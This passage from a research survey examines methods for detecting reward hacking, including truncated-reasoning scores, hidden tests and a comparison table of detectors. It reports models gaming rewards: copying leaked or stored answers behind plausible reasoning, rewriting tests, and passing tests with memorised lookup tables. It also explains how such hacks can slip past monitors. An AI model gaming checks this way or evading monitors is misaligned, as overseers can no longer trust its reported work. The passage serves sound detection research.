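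### Measuring how much reasoning the reward needs

A hack is often easier than the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this to detect hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention. They cut off a model's reasoning at several points, made it answer immediately, and calculated the answers' average proxy reward at each point. They plotted this reward against the share of the reasoning used and took the area under the curve as the score.

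If a model solves the task honestly and can earn the reward only after 90% of its reasoning, the area is about 0.1. The area rises to about 0.9 if the model copies a leaked answer that it could give after 10%. Wang and colleagues treated an area above the model's average before reinforcement learning as a sign of hacking.

In one of their experiments, the prompt for each mathematics problem contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. Qwen2.5-3B learned to use it while writing plausible reasoning. Their method detected these hacks with an F1 score close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, their method scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. They also tracked the KL divergence from the starting model, but it did not help detect the hacking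 because it rose similarly in runs with and without hacking.

This method needs written reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't have to be readable or sound human. In principle, it could work on a model whose reasoning had drifted into a private code. However, the method's threshold assumes that the starting model doesn't hack. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests from the first training steps, although most of those attempts failed. A starting model that already takes shortcuts could therefore raise the threshold and hide later hacking.

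The method also fails when a hack takes as much reasoning as honest work. This may have been true of o3's search for the stored answer in the graphics-chip task. An honest model can also look suspicious if it knows the answer early and keeps writing. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a small model stopped writing any reasoning before its hacks, so there was no reasoning to cut off. All their models had learned to follow instructions before the experiment, and the KL coefficient was between 0.001 and 0.01.

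### A better measure of the true reward

The oldest check is to measure the true reward, or something closer to it than the training reward, and keep that measurement out of training. Ibarz and colleagues did this when they compared the learned reward with the hidden Atari score. The check measures what the agent achieved, so it doesn't depend on how the behaviour looks or which prior the agent started from. For example, a lookup table with a convincing comment fails on dates it doesn't contain, just as a row of if-statements does.

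*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. Every agent could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

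The gap is a good measure of unfinished work but measures cheating less reliably. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if many had honestly tried and failed to make the parts work together. As *Countdown-Code* points out, passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. Of 14 such submissions that Gabor and colleagues examined, seven were hacks, three used a method that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts. On problems with a clear correct answer, GPT-5 did better as a judge, with one false alarm and no known misses, although the sample contained few hacks.

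Hidden tests can also miss a hack that produces the right result, as when o3 copied correct answers from a file in Thaman's experiments. For essays, advice and research, there may be no hidden test, so designers have to rely on the same human judgements that made the proxy reward flawed. If designers use a hidden measure to choose between models, it becomes another proxy that those models can exploit.

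### Detectors and training conditions

The table shows how much evidence exists for each kind of detector under three training conditions. "Tested" means an experiment applied the detector or check in that condition, "inferred" means the entry rests on related evidence, and "unknown" means none of these studies provides a good basis for an answer.

| Detector | No human prior | Human initialisation only | Human prior with KL penalty |
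|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or watching the output | Tested: a false grasp fooled human judges | Inferred: some exploits contained obvious nonsense | Tested: GPT-4 partly separated exploits from genuine answers |
| Reading the reasoning | Inferred: a private code would be unreadable | Tested: Olmo described its hacks, while Qwen often didn't | Tested: both described them less often |
| Comparing action probabilities with a reference policy | Tested: mixed results with a small trusted network | Tested: worked well on drastic hacks in simulations | Tested: KL divergence didn't separate hacking from honest runs under a weak penalty |
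| Reading the reward model's activations | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: worked well on familiar kinds of hack |
| Reading the policy's activations | Unknown | Inferred: worked after supervised training on hacks | Tested: worked on one exploit under a weak penalty |
| Measuring reasoning effort | Unknown | Inferred: worked under a very weak penalty | Tested: beat monitors that read the reasoning |
| Measuring a held-out true reward | Tested: revealed hacking in simulated traffic | Tested: revealed hacking by cloned policies | Tested: revealed falling quality in RLHF |

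Comparing entries across a row can't show the effect of the prior, because the experiments used different models, tasks and exploits. The missing experiment would vary only the prior, keeping the task and available exploits the same, and measure how many hacks each detector missed and how many honest attempts it flagged. Simulated traffic would suit this well, since an agent can start learning to drive from scratch or from a clone of human driving, with or without a KL penalty. With language models, researchers could vary the strength of the penalty and how often the pretraining text describes each exploit.

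The agents would probably learn different exploits, which would make their detection rates hard to compare. Researchers could plant both familiar and obscure loopholes, using the method in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* to record each use with certainty. They could first measure which loopholes each agent found, then compare detection only among agents that used the same loophole equally often. This would separate the prior's effect on which exploits an agent chooses from its effect on how well the agent's behaviour hides them.
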